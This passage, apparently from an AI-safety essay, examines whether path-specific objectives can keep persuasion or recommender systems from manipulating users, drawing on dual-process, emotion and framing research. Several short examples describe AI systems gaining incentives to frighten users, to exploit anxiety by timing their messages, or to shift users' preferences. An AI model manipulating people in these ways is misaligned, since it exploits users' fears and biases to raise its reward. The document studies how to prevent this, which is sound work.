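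A weaker incentive doesn't guarantee less harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested an earlier method that regularly moves recommenders between groups of users. They describe it as weakening the incentive to change preferences without removing it. In their simulation, preferences drifted less at first but more in the end, because the method also made the recommender more accurate, and accurate recommendations themselves caused drift.

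Blocking part of fear's influence can even create a new incentive to frighten people. Suppose fear still makes people read but also puts them off booking, so that the chance of a booking is $0.2+0.3E-0.2F$. The statistics alone give a 0.35 chance of a booking, and adding the story lowers it to 0.3, so an ordinary agent leaves the story out. If the developer cuts the arrow from fear to choice, the agent's score no longer drops for bookings that fear prevents. The statistics and story together then score 0.5, against 0.35 for the statistics alone, so the agent includes the story. A developer can't rule this out without knowing how fear affects both what people read and what they then do.

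## Are reasoning and intuition separate processes?

To split the model of the person, a developer needs a psychological theory that restricts how appraisal and heuristic cues can work. Dual-process theory looks like an obvious candidate. It is a family of theories that distinguish intuition, which is fast, automatic and effortless, from deliberation, which is slow and effortful and uses working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it. Psychologists also call the two System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

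In the best-known version, intuition supplies an answer first and deliberation sometimes steps in to correct it. The heuristic path would then be a message's effect through intuition, and the evidence path its effect through deliberation. A developer could separate the two by experiment, requiring some users to respond to a message within seconds, or while memorising something else, and letting others take their time. Bookings in the first group would show the effect of the heuristic path, and the difference between the groups would show what deliberation adds. But this works only if hurried or distracted users can't give the answers that deliberation produces.

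### What the theory's defenders now claim

Dual-process theorists used to publish long tables of contrasts: fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based, biased and correct. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, use a much shorter definition. In their definition, Type 2 processing needs working memory and lets people reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and makes little demand on working memory. The other contrasts are correlations that hold only under some conditions. Evans and Stanovich have also stopped using the label "System 1" because it groups together many different systems, from emotional regulation to skills practised until they are automatic.

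Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that intuition causes all the errors and deliberation produces all the correct answers. How well intuition works depends on the environment. In a benign environment, people respond to cues that have served them well before, and nobody exploits their reliance on those cues. An environment can turn hostile when others notice which cues trigger automatic responses and arrange those cues to their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. An AI system that learns which cues raise bookings would do the same, so a reliable cue could become unreliable once the system starts selecting it.

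Evans and Stanovich's evidence for two distinct types of processing includes experiments on arguments whose logic conflicts with common sense. In one set, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones, such as "some millionaires are not rich people". Time pressure or a memory task makes people rely more on believability and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions only made the problems harder, people would guess more, and both believability and logic would influence their answers less.

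This is a reasonable case that the two processes differ, but the developer also needs to be able to tell from the theory which responses come from which process.

### The two trays

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds one red marble and nine white ones, and the large tray holds nine red and 91 white. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, yet many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the traditional view, people count the red marbles intuitively and take the white ones into account only when they deliberate.

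De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls the last part of this account the exclusivity assumption, meaning that only deliberation can produce a particular answer. Psychologists have made the same assumption about moral choices, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and about choices between selfishness and sharing. If this assumption is right, a developer can infer from a person's answer which process produced it, so anyone who picked the small tray must have deliberated.

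Some evidence supports exclusivity. People who give the supposedly deliberate answer tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure or a memory task makes that answer less common. But the effects are small. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which such constraints cut accuracy from about 62% to 52%. If correct answers depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much further. A meta-analysis of sharing experiments found that limiting deliberation raised the rate of generous choices by about three percentage points.

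### What people answer first

Researchers can test exclusivity more directly by asking people to answer the same problem twice, first with whatever comes to mind and then with as much time as they like. If deliberation corrects intuition, people whose second answer is right should usually have got the first one wrong.

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments of this kind. Some problems involved base rates. For example, an event is attended by 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and one attendee is described as strong. The description fits the stereotype of a boxer, but technicians far outnumber boxers. Other problems were logical arguments whose conclusions were misleadingly believable or unbelievable.

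In the first experiment, they only told people to answer quickly. In the second, they set a deadline of three seconds, because people in a pretest had needed nearly that long just to read a problem and click on an option. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, and the fourth combined the dots with the deadline. Across the four experiments, the answers to problems where intuition and logic conflict were as follows:

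| First and final answer | Base-rate problems | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |

When people's final answer was correct, their first answer had already been correct in 74.8% of cases on base-rate problems and 87.6% on logical arguments. The deadline and the dots didn't lower the share of answers that were correct both times. Deliberation corrected only about 15% of wrong first answers on base-rate problems and 11% on arguments. Most people were still biased and typically answered wrong both times.

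Some of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses, since each problem had two options. The control problems, in which the intuitive answer was also the logical one, help estimate how many. If people only followed the intuitive answer or guessed, their rates of correct first answers on the two kinds of problem would add up to 100%. They add up to about 126% for base rates and 123% for arguments. By this rough estimate, about a quarter of first answers followed the logic, and guesses could account for about a fifth of the correct first answers on base-rate problems and half of those on arguments. The raw percentages therefore probably overstate how often people intuit the logic, but exclusivity still fails.

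Later studies suggest that these intuitions are linked to cognitive ability, and that a little teaching can make deliberate thinking intuitive. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, found that cognitive ability correlated more strongly with answering correctly at first (0.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (0.22). Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, gave people a short explanation of the logic behind such problems. Afterwards, people's first, hurried answers were correct more often, and the improvement lasted at least two months.

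Deliberation still has some effect. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* reports two-response tests on about 400 people, whose final answers contained fewer errors than their first ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. No experiment can show that the first answer involved no deliberation at all. De Neys concedes that dual-process theory gives no threshold, in seconds or in mental load, at which intuition ends, so a defender of exclusivity can always argue that the deadline for the first answer left time to deliberate.

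### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Recent experiments have extended the two-response method beyond the classic puzzles. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah. On the traditional account, people who make this mistake have no sense that they are wrong, and avoiding it takes deliberate correction. Beucler and colleagues conclude from three experiments that this account needs revision. Beucler (2026) applies the method to creativity, and Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024) apply it to pattern-completion items like those in intelligence tests. If correct intuitions come from practice, they should be rarer on such items, which few people have practised.

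Beauvais (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, examined whether people could explain their correct answers. In two of three tasks, people who had deliberated were more likely to cite the right logical principle than people who had answered under time constraints. Deliberation may therefore matter more for giving reasons than for reaching the answer. This is relevant to a developer who wants to protect users' ability to explain their choices, though the developer can't observe that ability from bookings.

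Most of this evidence comes from Western samples. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA-JTF3* is a planned experiment on whether people in other cultures correct their errors in the same way. These studies also use puzzles and trick questions with known right answers, whereas there is usually no known right answer to a persuasive message about screening.

### How intuitions could compete

De Neys keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but changes how they interact. In his model, a problem can trigger several intuitions at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. One possible measure of the resulting uncertainty is

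$$U = 1-|I_1-I_2|,$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the strengths of the two leading intuitions. When $U$ rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate.

Suppose a pre-ticked box gives a user of the health app an urge of strength 0.9 to book, and a memory of an unpleasant test gives an urge of strength 0.3 to refuse. Then $U$ is 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.7, so the user books without further thought. If the urge to refuse had strength 0.8 instead, $U$ would be 0.9 and the user would stop to think. Deliberation then strengthens or weakens the intuitions until $U$ falls below the threshold.

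This explains why someone can have the right intuition and still give the wrong answer if a competing intuition is much stronger. It also means deliberation doesn't necessarily improve the answer. De Neys notes that people may use it to look for an argument for what their intuition already suggested. Evans and Stanovich report something similar from a card puzzle, in which people who had chosen the cards named in the question defended their choice by appealing to logic.

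### Weaker exclusivity, or no systems at all

Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, distinguishes between generating an answer and selecting it. Intuition may generate both "small tray" and "large tray", but deliberation could still select the small one. Dewey accepts that psychologists have often misclassified answers and recommends claiming only that some answers are more likely than others to come from deliberation. This could be enough for comparing averages in a laboratory, but a training objective would apply the classification to every user, including those for whom the likely label is wrong.

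Another objection, from Low, Butterfill and Michael in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, is that De Neys looked at too narrow a range of tasks. They point to research on how people track what others believe. In one experiment, children learned that a character had a false belief, and bet on which of two slides he would come down. The younger children bet everything on the wrong slide, but looked at the correct one as he was about to appear. Low and colleagues treat the glance as fast processing and the bet as slow, in which case the fast process was correct and the slow one wrong.

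Low and colleagues also describe a mistake that seems to belong to the fast process alone. When a task depends on someone mistaking one object for another, young children and adults both look in the wrong place, although their spoken answers improve with age as usual. They infer that the two processes don't fully overlap. In another commentary published with De Neys's article, March, Olson and Gaertner make a similar case for threats. They flashed pictures for about 15 to 21 milliseconds, too briefly for viewers to describe, and threatening ones still produced stronger bodily reactions. So some responses may belong to only one process, but researchers have to establish this for each response, and eye movements and reactions to flashed pictures have little in common with a decision to book an appointment.

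Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, reject the division into two systems. They argue that the distinction is real only if speed, effort and intention vary together closely enough to reflect one underlying dimension. They say nobody has shown this, and they cite processes that are fast but intentional, and others that are spontaneous but take effort. They propose that psychologists ask how much time and effort a kind of problem takes, without assigning it to a system.

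Evans and Stanovich had already answered a similar criticism by saying that the features don't need to line up perfectly if one of them defines the distinction. Their definition, based on working memory, holds up better against Melnikoff and Bargh's counterexamples than the old table does, but it is less useful to a developer. In the old table, automatic thinking was also biased thinking, so blocking one would block the other. Under the new definition, bias is only correlated with automatic thinking, so a developer who blocks automatic responses also blocks many accurate ones.

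### Two routes to persuasion, or one

Psychologists of persuasion had their own dual-process theories, which are closer to what the app does. The best known is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the merits of a message's claims. The model describes a continuum between two routes to persuasion. People who are motivated and able to elaborate take the central route, and their attitudes depend on how good the arguments are. People who aren't take the peripheral route and respond to simple cues, such as an attractive speaker or the sheer number of arguments.

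In a well-known experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students consider a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some students believed the exam might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years off. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who thought the exam might affect them, while the others were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class.

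In the model, one feature of a message can play several roles, so arguments don't always belong on the evidence path, or expertise on the heuristic path. For example, a shampoo advertisement might show a person with beautiful hair. A viewer who isn't thinking much may like the shampoo more because an attractive person is holding it, which makes the hair a cue. A viewer who is thinking carefully may treat the hair as evidence of what the shampoo does. For someone in between, it may be a reason to pay attention to the rest of the advertisement. Petty, Wegener and Briñol (2023), in *How research on persuasion can inform dual-process models of judgment*, argue that persuasion models predate De Neys's criticisms and often avoid them. The model's flexibility supports their point, but it also means that nobody can draw the app's graph from the message alone.

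Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson went further in 1999 and proposed a single route. On their view, a cue and an argument are both evidence, and people use both in the same way, though some evidence is harder to use. Someone who trusts an expert reasons that experts are usually right, that this person is an expert, and that the claim is therefore probably true. Someone who reads a statistic also combines it with a background belief to reach a conclusion.

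Kruglanski and Thompson argued that the classic experiments had confused the kind of information with its difficulty. The description of the source was usually a short line at the start, while the arguments were long and came later. When they made the source description long and complicated, it had more influence on people who cared about the issue. When they made the arguments short and put them first, people who cared less also responded to them.

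Defenders of two routes can accept these results, because the elaboration likelihood model classifies how people process information, not what the information is about. The disagreement is then whether easy and difficult inference are different in kind. Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich reply that any process a computer can model can be described as rule-following, so the description can't settle whether the mechanisms are distinct. Brain imaging hasn't settled it either. *Persuasion Neuroscience* (2021) leaves open whether dual-process frameworks match what the brain does.

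### Labelling an arrow "heuristic"

The choice between these theories can change which message the app sends. Suppose that 20% of users book after a plain reminder and 40% book after a message with a photograph of a doctor in a white coat who recommends screening. Half of the users weigh the recommendation as expert testimony, while the other half just respond to the coat. The recommendation raises the chance of booking by the same amount in both groups. A third message, with statistics, gets 35% of users to book, entirely through appraisal.

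| Rule for labelling the doctor's influence | Score of doctor message | Score of statistics | Message the app sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By content: a white coat is always a heuristic cue | 0.20 | 0.35 | Statistics |
| By process: heuristic only for users who don't weigh it | 0.30 | 0.35 | Statistics |
| Single route: all of it is evidence | 0.40 | 0.35 | Doctor |

The first rule is easy to apply, but it gives the app no credit for telling people what their doctor thinks, even when they have good reason to care. The third rule leaves almost nothing to block. No theory of processing speed can determine whether a trusted doctor's advice is a bias or good information.

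The second rule is closest to the purpose of the split objective. Under this rule, though, the same photograph has to act through different arrows in different people, so the developer has to find out who weighed it. A response deadline won't show this. On Bago and De Neys's base-rate problems, a deadline would assign about three quarters of the correct final answers to the heuristic path, because people gave those answers immediately.

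Teaching makes this worse. Suppose the app explains why users should ask how many people in a thousand a disease affects before they worry about a headline. At first they have to work this out, and the app gets credit through the evidence path. With practice they do it at a glance, using little working memory. If "heuristic" means automatic, the developer would then have to relabel this response as a heuristic and hold it at its default value, so the app would get no further credit for messages that rely on what it taught.

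De Neys's model also has arrows in both directions. Conflicting intuitions start deliberation, and deliberation changes how strong the intuitions are. The path-specific calculation works on graphs without loops, so the developer would need a separate pair of nodes for each moment of thought. An early heuristic cue would then affect later appraisal, just as fear did when it made people read. If the developer cut only the arrow from the cue to the choice, the app would still have an incentive to send cues that clash with what the user feels, because the clash makes the user stop and read.

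## Can emotion be separated from the weighing of evidence?

Holding fear at its default value makes sense only if fear is distinct from appraisal and people can still weigh evidence properly when their fear doesn't respond to a message. Research on brain damage gives some reason to doubt the second condition.

### The Iowa gambling task

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down at the front of the brain, keep average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* says they act against their long-term interests because they fail to weigh short-term against long-term consequences. The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that good and bad experiences attach bodily signals to the options that led to them,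 and that these signals steer later choices. On this hypothesis, a patient who lacks the signals can think about a bad option but feels no warning against it.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws they will get. Every card wins money, and some cards also lose it:

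| Deck | Win per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

*Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. Patients and healthy players both favoured decks A and B at first. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients didn't. The Iowa team also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. It changed in healthy players as they chose among the decks and stayed low in the patients. The team concluded in 1997 that unconscious emotional signals had steered the healthy players towards the good decks before they knew which decks were good.

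The patients resemble the imaginary user in the split objective, whose fear stays the same whatever message they read. If the Iowa team is right, the developer may be scoring messages by how they affect someone who makes bad decisions. The resemblance is partial, because the objective holds one emotion fixed for one message, while the patients have lived without the signals for years.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than the Iowa team's open-ended questions revealed. They asked 20 players the original questions and another 20 detailed questions about each deck's wins, losses and average result. Answers to the detailed questions showed that players knew which decks were good much earlier than the original questions had suggested, and their choices tended to follow that knowledge.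 So conscious knowledge could explain the healthy players' choices without any unconscious signal.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that this experiment included no patients and no skin measurements. They also argued that people often know which option is better but don't take it, so emotion may affect whether they act on what they know. Maia and McClelland answered that they hadn't set out to refute the hypothesis, only to show that the game could be explained without it.

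Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed Maia and McClelland's data and found a pattern that fits neither side. Decks A and B lose the same amount in the long run, yet players asked the original questions drew from B 27 times on average and from A only 14. They seem to have liked B because its losses are rare. Players still drew from the good decks 59 times in 100 with the original questions and 64 with the detailed ones, but the hypothesis predicts that they would steadily avoid both bad decks, and they didn't.

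Stocco and Fum (2007) recount that other critics have questioned what the skin responses mean and what exactly is wrong with the patients. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that it is unclear whether the emotions in the card game come before the choices or after them. Whichever side is right about the game, the patients have real difficulties in daily life, so a developer can't assume that someone reasons better, or even as well, when their emotions don't respond.

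### Shared machinery

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa objects more generally that the brain doesn't divide into cognitive and emotional parts. He argues that both kinds of processing emerge from networks that span regions once assigned to one or the other. *Emotion Beyond Bias* gives the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate as examples. Researchers often call these regions emotional, but they are just as active during effort, uncertainty and cognitive control. On this account, "emotional" and "rational" thinking are different configurations of the same networks.

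*The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions*, a 2015 review that Pessoa co-wrote with Okon-Singer, Hendler and colleagues, reports that stress and anxiety can profoundly affect attention, working memory and cognitive control. Deliberation depends on these abilities, so anxiety can affect it too. The review adds that these effects often outlast the emotional episode. A message that frightens someone on Monday may still affect how they read on Tuesday, and the developer would have to block that delayed effect too.

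There is some evidence of a division between emotion and cognition. According to *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex*, brain imaging suggests that the upper part of the anterior insula is more involved in cognitive tasks and the lower part in emotional ones, but the paper adds that the traditional separation probably misses how closely the two are related. John, Bullock and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction*, argue that the connections between the brain areas involved are too complex to fit a picture of two forces competing for control. *Steps Toward an Integrative Clinical Systems Psychology* takes a middle position, treating emotion and cognition as distinguishable and describing them as "coupled but buffered".

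A developer can't settle this question from anatomy alone. Fear and appraisal could share brain tissue and still be separate variables, just as two separate programs can run on the same chip. The graph requires modularity, and Pessoa's view casts doubt on that if calming someone down changes how the same network weighs evidence.

A developer could try to write those changes into the appraisal function, but would need to know how large they are. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* broadly accepts Pessoa's description of the brain but argues that it does little to help quantify how the networks behave.

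### Fear as a judgement of danger

According to appraisal theories, emotions depend on judgements about a situation. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) contrast emotions with moods. People are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something, because the judgement behind the anger identifies its source. Similarly, someone who fears a test result has judged that it threatens them.

This could mean that the judgement causes the fear or that it is part of the fear. Suppose a patient learns from a report that a lump is malignant. If judgement causes fear, the graph needs an arrow from appraisal to fear, which the developer can cut. The score then describes an unusual but imaginable patient, who understands the report but feels as calm as after a routine letter.

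If the judgement is part of the fear, the developer can't remove the whole fear and keep the judgement. The developer could at most hold fixed the rest of the fear, such as the racing heart and the feeling of dread. That might be enough to discourage an app from causing dread, but "fear" in the graph would no longer mean what people ordinarily mean by it.

Some fear may need no such judgement. Robert Zajonc proposed around 1980 that feeling can come before thinking, and viewers' reactions to threatening pictures that March, Olson and Gaertner flashed too briefly for them to describe are evidence for this. These reactions would justify an arrow to fear that bypasses appraisal. But people can react to a picture of a snake almost at once, while they have to read and understand the word "malignant" before it can frighten them. The evidence therefore supports a separate affect path more strongly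 for images, sounds and perhaps tone of voice than for frightening facts.

### Moods from elsewhere

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the decision causes it and incidental if it comes from somewhere else. Fear of cancer is integral to a decision about screening, whereas irritation from a traffic jam is incidental to it. Incidental emotion is easier to separate from evidence because it carries no information about the decision.

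Schwarz and Clore studied how an incidental mood affects a judgement. One theory was that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind. Their theory was that people ask themselves how they feel about something and mistake their mood for the answer. If so, people should stop relying on the mood once they have another explanation for it.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports two experiments. In one, 61 students sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives. The researchers told some of them that the room made people feel tense and depressed. For these students, recalling a sad event had little effect on how satisfied they said they were with their lives, even though they had just spent up to 25 minutes describing the event.

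In the other, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretended to be calling from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave higher ratings on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. In both experiments, having something to blame their mood on affected people's ratings only if they were in a bad mood.

The effect of the weather hasn't held up. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes an analysis by Feddersen and colleagues of about 90,000 answers to an Australian survey, in which the weather made practically no difference to life satisfaction. Lucas and Lawless found no effect among a million Americans, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original difference of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale was also implausibly large, since other research puts the gap between recently married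 and recently widowed people at about 1.5.

The replications may have failed because weather has little effect on mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 1,233 Germans in which the weather had only a tiny association with bad moods and none with good ones. Schwarz objected to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and that the surveys hadn't measured mood. Simonsohn agrees that the failed replications don't refute the theory. They do remove its most famous evidence. What remains is the experiment in the soundproofed room and a few others that Schwarz and Clore cite, in which specific emotions also lost their influence once people had reason to think them irrelevant.

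Incidental emotion can still affect choices. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, replicated an earlier finding that sad people will pay more to buy things.

If Schwarz and Clore's theory is right, even an incidental mood acts through appraisal, because people treat it as information. Cutting only the arrow from mood to choice would miss this influence, just as it would miss the influence of fear that makes people read. Emotions can also change category over time. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into an irritable mood that the person no longer connects with its cause.

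### What fear appeals show

Campaigns against smoking, drink-driving and disease often try to frighten people, and decades of experiments have tested whether this works. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with over 27,000 participants. People who saw a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions and behaviour that fitted the message than people who saw a milder message or none. The effect was 0.43 when the appeal included assurance that the recommended action would work or that people could do it, and 0.21 when it included neither. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired, and very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

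Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two kinds of reassurance separately. The average effect across 158 comparisons, many of them from the earlier analysis, was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message said the action works and 0.18 when it didn't. Telling people they could carry out the action made no difference. Only one study had varied the two kinds of reassurance independently, so the contrast comes mostly from comparing different studies.

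Whether people act on these messages is less certain. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured vaccinations, and in that article the frightening version made no difference.

A developer can learn less about fear from these results than it might seem. A typical fear appeal also contains facts, such as that one woman in fourteen will develop breast cancer and that many die of it. The facts could have changed people's minds without frightening them. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied fear appeals and not fear itself, since fear was measured in only 71 of the 248 samples, and that disgust or anger might explain part of the effect. Asking people about their feelings afterwards wouldn't necessarily settle this. *Why it is good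 to communicate the bad* argues that self-reports make it almost impossible to tell cause from effect when a message's framing influences emotion.

A smaller analysis shows how much depends on this. *Threatening communication* (2013) included only experiments that varied the threat and the reassurance independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a threat changed behaviour only if people had strong reassurance about the recommended action, and reassurance changed behaviour only if the threat was high. This disagrees with Tannenbaum and colleagues' effect of 0.21 without reassurance, and six studies are few. But suppose it is right, and that the chance of someone getting vaccinated is

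$$P(\text{vaccinate}) = 0.2+0.5RT,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the message convinces them that the vaccine works and $T$ is 1 if it conveys a serious threat.

If $T$ stands for fear, the developer holds it at 0 and every message scores 0.2. An app would get no credit even for truthfully explaining that the vaccine works, so blocking the affect path would be no more selective than blocking the whole person. If $T$ stands for the belief that the disease is dangerous, it belongs to appraisal, and a message that explains both the danger and the vaccine scores 0.7. The experiments fit both readings because they varied the threat in the message, not the reader's fear.

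The balance between emotion and argument also varies by culture. Ng, See and Cheung (2025), in *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*, analysed 133 samples from 22 countries and found that emotional appeals were more persuasive than appeals to belief in collectivist cultures. A formula fitted to users in one country could therefore misestimate the affect path in another.

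### Which emotions to block

A developer could block all emotion, only incidental emotion, or only emotion out of proportion to the facts. The choice affects what a system does. In an invented example, a flood-warning app earns reward when residents leave their homes, and each leaves with probability $0.1+0.3E+0.5F$, where $F$ now runs from 0 to 1. The app can send a plain notice, a reading from the river gauge, the plain notice with ominous music, or a photograph of people who drowned in a flood elsewhere. The gauge reading frightens residents only a little, because few can tell from it how much danger they are in.

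To block disproportionate fear, the developer counts fear only up to the level the danger warrants. That level might be 0.2 if the water will be ankle-deep and 1 if it will cover the roofs.

| Message | $E$ | $F$ | All fear blocked | Incidental fear blocked | Excess fear blocked, shallow flood | Excess fear blocked, deadly flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice (default) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
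| Gauge reading | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Notice with music | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Photograph | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Blocking all fear is the simplest rule to apply. Once the developer has decided what counts as fear and chosen a default, nobody has to judge whether a particular fear is reasonable. With this rule, the app sends the gauge reading, which most people would want in a shallow flood. In a deadly flood, 50% of residents leave, whereas 60% would have left if the app had sent the photograph.

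Applying the same rule to other emotions could have odd moral results. De Neys describes and disputes a dual-process account in which an intuitive emotional response makes people refuse to sacrifice one person to save five. A developer who relied on this account would give an assistant no credit for a message that made someone recoil from killing.

Blocking all fear also doesn't stop a system from exploiting fear it didn't cause. If anxious people are easier to persuade, an app that sells flood insurance could wait to send its message until a disaster elsewhere is in the news. Its customers would have been just as anxious under the default message, so holding fear at that level changes nothing. A developer could prevent this by fixing fear at a calm level instead of the customer's current level.

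Blocking only incidental fear looks more reasonable because it leaves people free to be frightened by real dangers, but the developer has to decide which fears are incidental, and the graph doesn't contain the answer. The music seems clearly incidental. A siren may be just as frightening, but it is also information in a town where it is the agreed signal to leave. The photograph shows a real flood, though not this one. If the developer counts the fear it causes as incidental, the photograph's score drops from 0.60 to 0.10 and the app sends the gauge reading instead, although the residents would react to the photograph exactly as before.

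The label can even depend on the question a person is answering. Suppose a week of rain makes a visitor miserable. The misery is incidental if the visitor is rating their life as a whole, but integral if they are deciding whether to move to that town. The arrows from rain to mood and from mood to judgement are the same in both cases, but rain matters only to the second question, and that is a fact about the world.

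To block only excess fear, the developer needs to know even more. In the last two columns of the table, the messages and the residents' reactions are identical, but the app sends the gauge reading in a shallow flood and the photograph in a deadly one. The developer therefore needs an estimate of the danger. That estimate can't come from what the residents believe after reading the message, because the app could then raise the permitted level of fear by exaggerating. The developer must also decide how much fear a given danger warrants, and reasonable people with the same information may disagree.

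People can at least compare their fear of a flood with the river authority's forecast of its depth, but they have no comparable forecast for many of the decisions they discuss with a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage.

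## When is a heuristic or bias a response to real information?

Heuristic cues raise a similar difficulty to the one fear raises. A developer who holds them at their default value assumes that people who respond to them are making a mistake. Psychologists have documented many such mistakes, usually by changing something they think shouldn't matter and observing that people's choices change too. But sometimes the change gives people a reason to choose differently. Blocking the response then discards information, just as counting every white coat as a heuristic cue discards the doctor's advice.

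### What a choice of words gives away

People rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". They are also more willing to accept a medical treatment described as having an 80% survival rate than one described as having a 20% mortality rate. Psychologists call these framing effects. The two descriptions in each pair are logically equivalent (if one is true, the other must be), so people who respond differently to them are usually considered irrational.

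Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, dispute that verdict. A patient who hears about the survival rate learns the rate, but also learns that the doctor chose to put it that way, and doctors don't choose their words at random. Let $A$ and $B$ be the events that a speaker uses one or the other of two equivalent descriptions, and let $C$ be some fact that matters to the listener's decision. If

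$$P(A\mid C)>P(A\mid \text{not } C),$$

then by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, $C$ is more probable after $A$ than after $B$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors mention survival rather than mortality 70% of the time when a treatment is better than usual and 40% of the time when it is worse. A patient who at first thinks the two equally likely should put the chance that the treatment is better at $0.7/(0.7+0.4)=0.64$ after hearing about survival, and at $0.3/(0.3+0.6)=0.33$ after hearing about mortality. This patient reasons correctly and still shows a framing effect. Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two descriptions information equivalent if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference that bears on the decision. They argue that a framing effect is a mistake only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

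Speakers do seem to choose words this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a six-sided die six times. The die had either one black side and five white ones or the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of people with the mostly white die described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. Listeners pick up on this. The researchers gave people a full glass and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one into the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full.

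Leong's *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (2020) tested whether such inferences cause the framing effect or merely accompany it. One group read a description in one of two frames and estimated what would be normal for that kind of thing. A second group received those estimates with a full, unframed description, and their ratings still differed according to which frame the first group had seen. People who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect for a player's shooting record, but not for a medical treatment. People who lack background knowledge seem to rely on the frame instead.

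A speaker's wording may reveal only the speaker's opinion. The sentence "girls are just as good as boys at math" treats boys as the standard, which leads some readers to conclude that boys are naturally better. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people, in which those who were better at detecting implied meanings were more likely to draw this conclusion. Readers who drew it had understood the writer correctly but may have formed a false belief about children. Those who recognised that such a sentence had influenced them were less affected, but only when it invoked a stereotype they had reason to reject.

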